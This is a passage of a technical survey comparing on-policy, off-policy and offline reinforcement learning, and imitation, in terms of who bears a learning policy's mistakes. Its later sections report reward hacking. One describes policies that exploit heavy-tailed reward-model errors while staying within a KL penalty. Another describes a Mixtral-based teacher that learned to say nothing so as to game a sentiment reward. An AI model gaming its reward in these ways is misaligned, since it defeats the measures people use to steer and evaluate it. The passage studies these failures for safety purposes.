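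To keep exploring, the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. It therefore has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff from each of the ten cells beside it. Ignoring the other random moves, the chance of falling during a whole crossing is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Falls lower the return by about 22 points per crossing on average, so a four-step detour is well worth taking.

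Sutton and Barto compare two methods that both estimate Q(s, a) and update it after every step. Sarsa, whose name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, is on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy. They move the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b)$$

Here a′ is the action the learner takes next, even if it is random, and the maximum is over all actions b it could take. The example has no discounting, so γ is 1.

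Suppose a cell beside the cliff is six steps from the goal. Going right from there has a value of −6, going up or left has a value of −8, and stepping off has a value of −113 (−100 for the fall and −13 for the 13 steps from the start). For a move into this cell, Q-learning's target is −1 − 6 = −7. Sarsa's target is usually also −7, but one time in forty the next action steps off the cliff and the target is −114, so it averages about −9.8.

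Sarsa thus lowers the value of each cell beside the cliff by nearly 3 points. The total penalty over ten such cells is much larger than that of a four-step detour, so Sarsa learns the longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route and follows the edge, where its random moves keep sending it off the cliff, so it collects less reward during training. Expected Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa, averages over the possible next actions instead of using only the one sampled, and it keeps Sarsa's advantage over Q-learning.

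Q-learning's values are still correct for a walker that never moves at random. If exploration stops after training, the Q-learning policy follows the edge in 13 steps without falling, while the Sarsa policy still takes the detour. If exploration gradually decreases instead, Sarsa's values change too, and both methods learn the shortest route.

Sarsa's caution therefore protects against the learner's own exploration, and it lasts only as long as the exploration does. This is valuable when training on a real system, but less relevant to a finished policy that no longer explores. Q-learning would also learn to avoid the edge if the environment caused the slips. For example, if the path were wet and every walker slid sideways one step in forty, the slides would appear in the outcomes of each action, which Q-learning takes into account.

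Sarsa lowers its values for the edge only after the learner has fallen off it, usually many times, so the example also does not show that on-policy learning is safe early in training.

### What a record can spare people

Learning from a record of expert decisions avoids those early falls. SRL-RNN, for example, learned off-policy from more than 20,000 hospital admissions. Its mistakes in training did not affect which drugs patients received, because doctors had treated them independently of the system.

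A learner can also go over a fixed record many times and combine pieces of evidence from it. In a hospital version of an example from Sutton and Barto, eight patients pass through condition B, and six of them recover. Only one of the eight came to B from a rare condition, A. That patient did not recover, so if recovery is worth 1, the average outcome after A is 0. Temporal-difference learning over the whole record gives A a value of 0.75, since A led to B and three quarters of the patients in B recovered.

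The second estimate is probably better for future patients, provided that the state includes everything relevant. If patients who come from A are frailer in some way the record doesn't show, 0.75 is too optimistic. But being able to learn about rare conditions from common ones is an advantage when the goal is low risk, because rare conditions have the fewest examples.

In principle, Q-learning can find the best policy from data that any other policy produced, as long as every action in every state keeps appearing in the data. Data from good experts breaks this condition because it contains few reckless actions, and therefore little evidence that such actions are bad.

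### How a critic comes to favour what nobody did

The missing evidence harms learning through the critic's target. For a recorded step from s to s′, the target is r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the actor would take in s′. The data include s′ but may not include that action there.

Suppose that every patient in a record had the usual insulin dose in the evening, and the critic has to judge a double dose as well:

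| Evening action | In the record | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Double dose | No | −5 | 4 |

The network has not trained on any input like this one, so its estimate of 4 is arbitrary. The actor maximises the critic's estimate, so it chooses the double dose. If a morning step has a reward of 0 and leads to this evening, and γ is 0.9, its target should be 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 but is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The morning action's value is then four times what it should be, even if that action appears in the record thousands of times. A patient who followed the policy would get a return of −4.5.

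The estimated value of an unseen action is as likely to be too low as too high, but underestimates do little damage because the actor avoids those actions and chooses ones with high estimates instead. If each of ten unseen doses independently has a 10% chance of being seriously overestimated, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be.

The error can also compound, because the same network estimates the morning and evening values, and raising one can raise the other. If each point added to the morning estimate adds 1.2 points to the estimate for the double dose, the next morning target rises by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 points. Each round then adds more than the last, and the estimates grow without limit.

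A learner that could act would soon correct the mistake by giving the double dose, observing a return of −5 and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), who named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that overestimates may even help such a learner, because they lead it to try actions it knows little about. A learner with only a fixed record cannot correct itself this way, but with a real patient, the correction would require giving somebody a double dose.

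### The original experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters by training DDPG, a standard off-policy actor-critic algorithm, to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They used three kinds of fixed data and never let the DDPG agent act during training.

The first record was broad, with a million steps from a learner that added a lot of random noise to its actions. The policy trained on this record did much worse than the learner that produced it, and its value estimates were highly unstable.

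Another experiment trained two learners side by side on identical data with the same algorithm, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. The two learners started from different random networks, so only the one in control got data about the actions it favoured. This is probably the best evidence for on-policy learning, because the learners shared the same data and algorithm and only one of them chose the actions.

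The remaining dataset held a million steps from an expert. When trained on it, the learner quickly began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Plain behaviour cloning did best on this dataset. Expert data therefore does not prevent this failure if the learner uses it only to train an ordinary critic.

Fujimoto and colleagues identify absent actions as one of three causes. The second is that when outcomes are partly random, a few recorded cases can mislead, as when a risky dose appears three times and happens to turn out well each time. The third is that the critic's training weights each action by how often it occurs in the record, so the critic may fit the expert's usual actions closely and the actor's preferred ones badly, even if both are present.

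Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) limits the choice of actions by using a generative model to propose ones similar to those recorded. Another network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and BCQ picks the one with the highest value under the critic. The method is roughly behaviour cloning with one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the allowed adjustment grow without limit.

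BCQ matched or beat the policy that generated the data in all three experiments. It also did much better than an expert whose record included 30% random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a version with a separate entry for each state and action does at least as well as the recorded policy when starting from any recorded state. The proof applies only where an action always has the same result in the same state, as in some simulations but not in the treatment of patients.

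The problem also occurs outside robotics and with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on Atari games, using datasets that each came from a single policy. The existing methods did worse than both a deep Q-network that learned by playing the games and the policy that generated the data. A version of BCQ adapted to discrete actions did better than all the existing methods.

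### What an imitation term does to the error

The supervised term in a joint objective has a similar effect to BCQ's limit. In the insulin example, suppose the double dose is 2 units from the usual dose on the actor's scale, so its squared error is 4. With w = 0.5, the double dose scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and the usual dose scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The actor therefore keeps to the usual dose, and the morning target returns to 0.9. The supervised term protects the critic as well as the actor because the critic's target depends on what the actor would do.

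The protection fails when the overestimate is large enough. At w = 0.5, the actor switches if the estimate for the double dose is above 5, and the error then spreads back to the morning as before.

When Fujimoto and Gu removed the imitation term from TD3+BC, the algorithm performed poorly except on some datasets of random actions. This exception is expected because a random policy tries nearly every action, so the critic has to estimate the values of few actions that are missing from the data.

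### Demonstrations and practice on robots

Robotics is a good field for comparing on-policy and off-policy learning, because researchers have added expert demonstrations to both. A robot's mistakes can damage its motors and the objects it handles, so the number of attempts it makes while learning is a measure of risk.

On the on-policy side, the best-known early method is the demonstration-augmented policy gradient (DAPG). Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer a nail. Each task had 25 demonstrations. The policy first cloned them and then practised, with this gradient for each update:

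$$g = \sum_{\text{own actions}} \nabla \log \pi(a|s)\,A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \nabla \log \pi(a|s)\,w(s,a)$$

The first sum is on-policy reinforcement learning, and the second is weighted behaviour cloning. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) describes the weight as decaying exponentially to zero during training. The demonstrations therefore guide early exploration, but nothing keeps the policy close to them by the end of training.

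The demonstrations reduced the practice needed to the equivalent of a few hours on a robot. They also led to more natural movements and to policies that coped better with changed conditions. Rajeswaran and colleagues argued that off-policy methods are less stable but tend to need less data when they work. They reported that DAPG did significantly better than DDPGfD, an off-policy method that adds the demonstrations to the past experience DDPG learns from.

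*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which applied DAPG to real robot hands, points out that on-policy learning needs new attempts for every update. With 50 attempts per update, 100 updates would take 5,000 attempts. An off-policy learner can reuse each attempt many times.

Off-policy methods have since become much stronger on real robots. RLPD draws half of each training batch from earlier data, such as demonstrations, and half from new practice. HIL-SERL builds on RLPD and lets a person take over the robot arm. It succeeded almost every time on nearly all its tasks. RLPD-GX adds a guardian to RLPD, and Physical Intelligence's RECAP also reuses old data.

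Instability was a reasonable objection in 2017, but it no longer rules out off-policy learning for robots. Collecting new experience is an important part of this success because it gives the critic evidence that a fixed dataset lacks. But the results don't show that an off-policy learner is low-risk on its own, because HIL-SERL also had a person watching the robot.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

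For language models, Zhao and colleagues classify learning by the source of its training text. Learning is on-policy if the current model generated the text, and off-policy if the text came from a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. Supervised fine-tuning on an expert's answers is off-policy by this definition. The distinction between online and offline learning is different and depends on whether new data keeps arriving.

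A bad answer during training usually harms nobody, so early mistakes are a much weaker argument against on-policy learning here than in a hospital. The more important risk is that training on a new task damages abilities the model already had, including careful behaviour that nobody thought to test.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with on-policy reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in simulation. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

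They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. This was sensible, since Limozin and colleagues found that poor settings and bugs had made SFT look worse than it was in other comparisons. As the new skill improved, performance on the old tasks stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

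Their explanation is that on-policy training tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time. The nearest policy that is always right keeps the two correct answers in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If the expert's examples contain only the rarer correct answer, SFT moves the model towards giving that answer every time. That policy is also always right, but its divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

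Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches the nearest solution under certain conditions, including that the reward is either 1 or 0. On-policy training can only reinforce answers the model already gives with some probability, whereas an expert's examples may be far from all of them.

### How strong the evidence is

To test the explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. Divergence from the starting network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method, while the size of the weight change accounted for at most 58%.

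In the language models, the figure for divergence was only 0.71, which is still a strong relationship but leaves a good deal unexplained. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats the 0.96 figure and describes forgetting as directly proportional to the divergence. But that figure comes from fitting a curve, rather than a straight line, to the results of the digit task.

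The theorem also doesn't quite match the measurements. It averages over the trained model's answers, while the best predictor of forgetting averages over the starting model's answers. On the digit task, the theorem's version predicted forgetting nearly as well, at 0.93.

A further experiment compared four ways of training on the chemistry questions:

| Training method | Who wrote the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
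|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| Reinforcing only correct answers | The model itself | No | Low |
| SimPO | Outside sources | Yes | High |
| SFT | Outside sources | No | High |

Lai and colleagues (2025) had also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to its use of wrong answers. The table supports the other explanation, at least for one task and one model, because the methods' results split according to who wrote the answers.

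The strongest support for off-policy training comes from the digit task, where Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the starting network and trained on those with SFT. That network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's balance between new skill and forgetting. Off-policy training can therefore cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when the examples are close to what the model already does. Someone with several acceptable expert answers to each question could train on those to which the model gives the highest probability.

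Shenfeld and colleagues did not test online off-policy methods or the largest models, and they don't know why a larger divergence causes forgetting. Also, staying close to the starting model keeps a policy close to an expert only if the starting model has already learned to copy that expert.

Research from 2026 gives some reasons to keep off-policy training. Zhao and colleagues point out that outside examples can teach behaviour that the model would not reliably produce on its own. Limozin and colleagues' Llama model needed SFT before it could learn much from rewards. In Lv and colleagues' Hybrid Post-Training, imitating an expert's solutions worked better than using them for off-policy reinforcement learning. These findings limit the case for on-policy training, but they concern how much a model learns, so they don't contradict the link between divergence and forgetting.

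### An expert's judgement of the learner's own attempts

*On-policy distillation* combines on-policy data with the supervised signal. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model assigns a probability to each token in it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token scores log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.9, it scores +0.59. Raising the average score is the same as lowering the student's KL divergence from the teacher, averaged over the student's own answers.

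The main weakness of copying is that the policy has no example to follow after a mistake the expert never made, such as driving off the road. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes, such as an error in the third line of a proof. However, the teacher must be available throughout training and competent in the unusual situations that a weak student creates. Hospital records can't provide this guidance because they contain only what doctors did in the situations that arose.

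*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) obtains a related signal without a separate teacher. The method first fine-tunes a model on demonstrations. The reward for a new answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the fine-tuned model and its probability under the original model, so an answer scores well if fine-tuning made it more likely. The fine-tuned model is then trained on-policy with this reward, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

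Mistral-7B averaged 30.0 over four kinds of test after SFT and 32.4 after the on-policy stage. Longer SFT lowered the average to 24.2, which suggests overfitting. But the on-policy stage also used questions from a second dataset, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole gain. With Llama-3-8B, instruction following improved a great deal, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions with written reasoning fell from 25.7 to 18.3.

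This reward can also make a policy overshoot the expert's behaviour. Suppose the original model gave a cautious answer 20% of the time and fine-tuning raised that to 50%, the expert's rate. The cautious answer now has a reward of log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, and the alternative has −0.47. If training includes a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model with a weight of 1, the best policy gives the cautious answer 80% of the time. In this example the policy becomes more cautious than the expert, but the reward would amplify recklessness in the same way if fine-tuning had made reckless answers more common.

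### Who takes the risk, and when

During data collection, on-policy learning on a real system exposes people to the learner's mistakes. Using an expert's record limits that exposure to the expert's own mistakes. But a record of careful decisions has gaps, and someone has to act less carefully to fill them. Rajeswaran and colleagues added small random movements to their demonstrations so that the policy would see a wider range of situations, which was harmless because the demonstrations took place in virtual reality. Doing the same with insulin would mean giving patients slightly wrong doses on purpose.

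An offline learner harms nobody during training, which is its greatest advantage. The danger is that it overestimates the value of an action and the error grows unnoticed, because the learner doesn't try the action during training to see the result. On-policy learning has no training stage separate from acting, since every update needs new attempts. Off-policy learning that collects new data also needs real attempts, but usually fewer.

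An offline policy does not interact with the people it affects until it is deployed. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of offline policies depended noticeably on exactly when training stopped. An online learner can return to an earlier version if the latest one does badly, but an offline learner has no new results for comparing versions. A small trial is likely to miss a rare fault. If a fault in a dosing policy harms one patient in 200, a trial with 16 patients has a 92% chance of harming none of them.

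On-policy practice makes a policy reliable only in the situations that the practice covers. In a pilot study for *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a simulated hand trained with DAPG in a small workspace succeeded more than 95% of the time there, but 69% of the time in the full workspace.

The choice between the two kinds of learning therefore decides mostly who is exposed to the policy's mistakes, and at what point:

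| How the policy learns | During data collection | During training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, on the real system | Patients, road users or the robot, from early mistakes and exploration | The same people, because every update needs new attempts | Later users, mainly in situations that practice did not include |
| On-policy, in a simulator | Nobody, apart from any risk in gathering data to build the simulator | Nobody | The first real users, wherever the simulator is wrong |
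| Off-policy, with new practice | People near the expert's demonstrations, then those near the learner's attempts | The same people, usually over fewer attempts | Later users, from overestimates that practice did not correct |
| Offline, from expert records | The expert's own patients, from the expert's mistakes | Nobody | The first patients, from extrapolation error and unfamiliar states |
| Language model, from its own answers | Nobody, as long as the answers have no outside effect | Nobody, on the same condition | Users, from faulty rewards or lost skills |

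## Whether closeness to the expert means low risk

Most of the methods described so far are meant to reduce risk by keeping the policy close to an expert. This can fail because a policy that is close to the expert in training may behave differently from the expert in use, or because behaving like the expert may not be good enough.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the return lost through imperfect copying can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task has T steps and the policy can lose at most 1 point of return at each. In the states the expert visits, a cloned policy has a chance e_t of choosing a different action from the expert at step t, and e is the average of these chances over all T steps.

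Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert and loses nothing. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most e_t. After that, the policy may be in a state that no example covers, and in the worst case it loses every remaining point, which is at most T. Adding up over the steps gives

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \times T \;=\; e\,T^2$$

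With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is the entire attainable return, so it doesn't guarantee any return for a policy that matches the expert 99% of the time.

A policy can match the expert on almost every step and still lose the entire return. Suppose it always gets the first of 100 steps wrong and matches the expert on the other 99. Its average error is 1%, but if nothing can undo the first mistake, its return is zero. Spreading the errors evenly helps only partly. With a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake at every step, the policy loses about 37 of the 100 points on average.

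### Learning to recover

Many mistakes are reversible, and in those cases the bound is far too high. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines u as the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The argument then hands control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Each extra step under the learner adds at most u, and only when the learner and expert would choose differently, so the total loss is at most ueT. If u is 5, the loss in the example is at most 5 points instead of 100.

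The catch is that e is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, which cloning neither measures nor reduces. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to reduce it:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
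4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat from the second step.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. More laps by the human expert did not improve the cloned policy, because most of the laps were alike and gave few examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about one lap of data in each, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies got stuck during training and then learned to get free.

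As in other on-policy learning, the learner has to make mistakes before it can learn from them, which is harmless in a game but can harm patients. Letting the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds reduces the number of bad states but does not eliminate them. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be close to T, and the improved bound is then no better than the original.

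Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can sometimes avoid quadratic growth in loss without any corrections. They analyze the chance that a policy departs from the expert at least once during a run. If a policy departs in 1% of runs, its average loss over 100 steps is at most 1 point, even if every departure is disastrous. For cloning with cross-entropy, they prove that the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps T, not T², for a given number of expert runs.

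The proof requires a deterministic expert, a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, and a network that can represent the expert exactly. When the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same state, as doctors do, the quadratic dependence on the number of steps can return unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues also prove that corrections such as DAgger's can't improve on cloning in general without further assumptions about the policy. They accept that corrections probably help in practice, and say that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

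### What an average distance hides

A policy can make a few grave errors even if its average difference from doctors' doses is small or its overlap with their prescriptions is high. Mean squared error is better at revealing such errors. Suppose one policy is always 1 unit off, while another matches the doctors in 96% of cases and gives 25 units too many in the rest. Both differ from the doctors by 1 unit on average, but the first has a mean squared error of 1 and the second has 25.

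Measures based on probabilities can also miss a rare, grave action. Suppose an expert chooses between two good doses 70% and 30% of the time, and a policy chooses them equally often. In another state, the expert would give a fatal dose once in a million times, and a policy gives it once in a hundred. Three measures compare these changes as follows:

| Measure | Equal use of two good doses | Fatal dose 1% of the time |
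|---|---|---|
| Extra cross-entropy loss | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| KL divergence from the expert | 0.087 | 0.082 |
| χ² divergence from the expert | 0.19 | 100 |

Under the usual supervised loss, the change involving the fatal dose counts as eight times smaller than the other change, because the loss averages over the expert's actions and the expert almost never gives that dose. KL divergence averages over the policy's actions, but it uses the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the expert's, so a 10,000-fold increase counts as only 9.2. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself.

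None of these measures accounts for harm, so all the figures would be the same if the rare dose were harmless. A guardian could block the fatal dose only if its rule covers that dose.

### Similar actions in different states

A policy can also stay close to the expert's actions everywhere and still reach states the expert never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. The training reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the expert would. Each dose was close to the expert's, but the small shortfalls added up, and the patients' glucose was typically far outside the healthy range.

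Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare policies by their *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They assume that the training reward, or *proxy*, has a correlation of r with the true reward over the states and actions of an expert, which they call the base policy. They then prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

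Both gains are measured relative to the expert, in standard deviations of each reward under the expert's policy, and χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the expert. They also show that, in general, almost none of the penalties on the distance between actions can give such a guarantee.

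They tested different penalties in simulation, with these median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Policy or penalty | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| The expert itself | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| KL between actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| KL between states and actions visited | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 |
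| χ² between states and actions visited | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

Training without a penalty led to collapse, and every penalty prevented it. For glucose, however, keeping only actions close to the expert's gave no improvement over the expert, while keeping both states and actions close achieved most of the possible gain.

These results use the best penalty weight for each method, chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. The choice of what to compare also mattered. In traffic, a χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18, well below the score for the penalty on actions. Occupancy is also harder to measure, because a second network has to learn to tell the policy's states and actions from the expert's. That requires running the policy, which is impossible with only a fixed hospital record.

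The two kinds of distance are equivalent for a language model that answers a single prompt, because the whole answer can count as one action. They can differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its earlier choices then affect what it encounters later.

### When a wrong reward defeats a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer. Training usually penalises the language model for moving away from its starting policy in KL divergence, to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail to limit the damage. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

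They treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The risk depends on how quickly large rewards become rare under the starting policy. In a *light-tailed* distribution, the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−t). In a *heavy-tailed* one, it falls more slowly, for example as 1/t³.

If the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policies have an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. They behave almost exactly like the starting policy but, very occasionally, produce something with an enormous reward. Suppose a policy gets a reward above t with probability 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to its average. The approximate divergences are:

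| Reward t | How often | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10 | 10,000,000 |

If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the policy can reduce its KL penalty by making extreme outputs rarer and more extreme. If the high rewards come from errors, the policy gains almost no true utility. "Catastrophic" here means no better than the starting policy, which isn't necessarily dangerous. But a policy with a small KL divergence can still be dangerous if its rare outputs are very harmful.

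The theorem shows only that such policies exist, so training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to rise together, which could still bring real gains. With a fixed cap on the divergence, they expect little or no gain in utility. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can raise utility to any level. However, they doubt that errors are independent in practice, and light tails alone don't guarantee this result.

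They looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models and found the rewards mostly consistent with light tails, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence (measured with natural logarithms) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against the problem in those models, but it isn't conclusive because nobody can search all possible text.

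One remedy is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) attributes its method's stability to a bounded reward. But bounding can introduce a different error. RL-DITR, for example, assigns the same lowest reward to a mildly low glucose reading and a life-threatening one.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence, a family of measures closely related to χ², keeps the reward from growing without bound. The proof covers moderately heavy tails but not ones as heavy as 1/t³. In the example above, though, χ² rises as the extreme outputs become rarer, so a penalty on it would at least discourage this strategy.

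### When the expert is itself a copy

A KL penalty often keeps the policy close to a model trained to imitate people, because the probabilities of people's own actions are unknown. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this weakens the protection considerably, since a policy can stay close to the model while acting very differently from the people it was trained to imitate.

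Suppose doctors never give a double dose in a certain situation. A cloned model has too few examples to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. An actor that raises this to 5% has a KL divergence of only 0.15 from the clone, but its divergence from the doctors' own policy is infinite. As with weighted imitation, an action is ruled out only if the clone gives it a probability of exactly zero, which a learned model rarely does.

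Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. One explanation is that people behave as they always have until some new event, then do whatever maximises the reward. Before the event, the data fit this explanation as well as the ordinary one. If this explanation takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator still gives it about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. After the event, an actor can therefore follow the reward-maximising policy with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, even if no human would behave that way.

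More data helps very little, because new events keep occurring and the simplest of them becomes more complex extremely slowly. But the imitator in the proof is idealised, and no computer can run it. The argument for danger also requires that nearly maximal reward is bad for people and that the actor is clever enough to get it.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral. The actor played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a total budget of 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing in return. The actor used most of its budget to establish the silence and almost none to continue it. The average was only 0.08 nats per token, so a limit on the average would not reveal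 the problem.

With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. A language model judge still preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat ones 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat ones 89% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats would allow a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 22,000 to occur in all of them. The researchers doubt that real teachers respond to a student with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the actor is further from people than from Mixtral.

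The test is small, with three or four training runs for each budget. The researchers discarded one of these runs because the actor had learned too little. Silence is also a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the test doesn't confirm that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple.

The proposed solution is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the expert assigns it. If one plausible model gives the double dose a probability of 1% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the system asks the expert for help. With high probability, a policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is at least as close to the real expert. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator, and it would still need an expert available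 to help, though less and less often.

### What an imperfect expert costs

Staying close to the expert can limit a policy's performance even when the copying succeeds. A perfect copy of the ship's controller takes more than twice as long as the best route on every trip. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models. A KL penalty made the trained policy much better with an ordinary reward model, but with one designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers, the policy did better without the penalty because the penalty had been excluding good policies.

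Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, calculated when rewards can improve on imitation from the same record. They consider tasks in which the total return is at most 1, such as those with a single reward for success. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the record contains it, so that C = 1 for a perfect expert. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on the return lost are

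$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C\,SH}{N}} + \frac{C\,SH}{N}$$

where S is the number of states, N is the number of recorded steps and H is the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ). The bound for offline reinforcement learning applies to a cautious method that lowers its value estimates where data are scarce.

The first term for cloning comes from the expert's own mistakes, so it does not shrink with more data. With 50 states, an effective length of 100 and a million recorded steps, the bounds for a perfect expert are 0.005 for cloning and 0.076 for offline reinforcement learning. If C rises to 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.505, while the bound for offline reinforcement learning stays at 0.076. The actual losses may be lower, but the bounds show that a long task can magnify an expert's small imperfections.

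With a perfect expert, no offline method can improve on cloning in general. The remaining loss comes from states missing from the data, and the recorded rewards provide no information about those states. Kumar and colleagues find that reward learning can still do better on expert data if the task has extra structure, such as having only a few states where taking the expert's action is critical. On long tasks, reward learning with sufficiently noisy data can even do better than cloning with expert data. Their experiments with robots, mazes and Atari games support this, if researchers tune the methods carefully. These results all assume that the recorded rewards are correct.

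### Departing only where the data are plentiful

A learner can also decide separately for each action whether to stay with the expert. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduces SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the record in each state. If the count is below a threshold, SPIBB keeps the probability that the expert, or *baseline*, gives the action. It assigns the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

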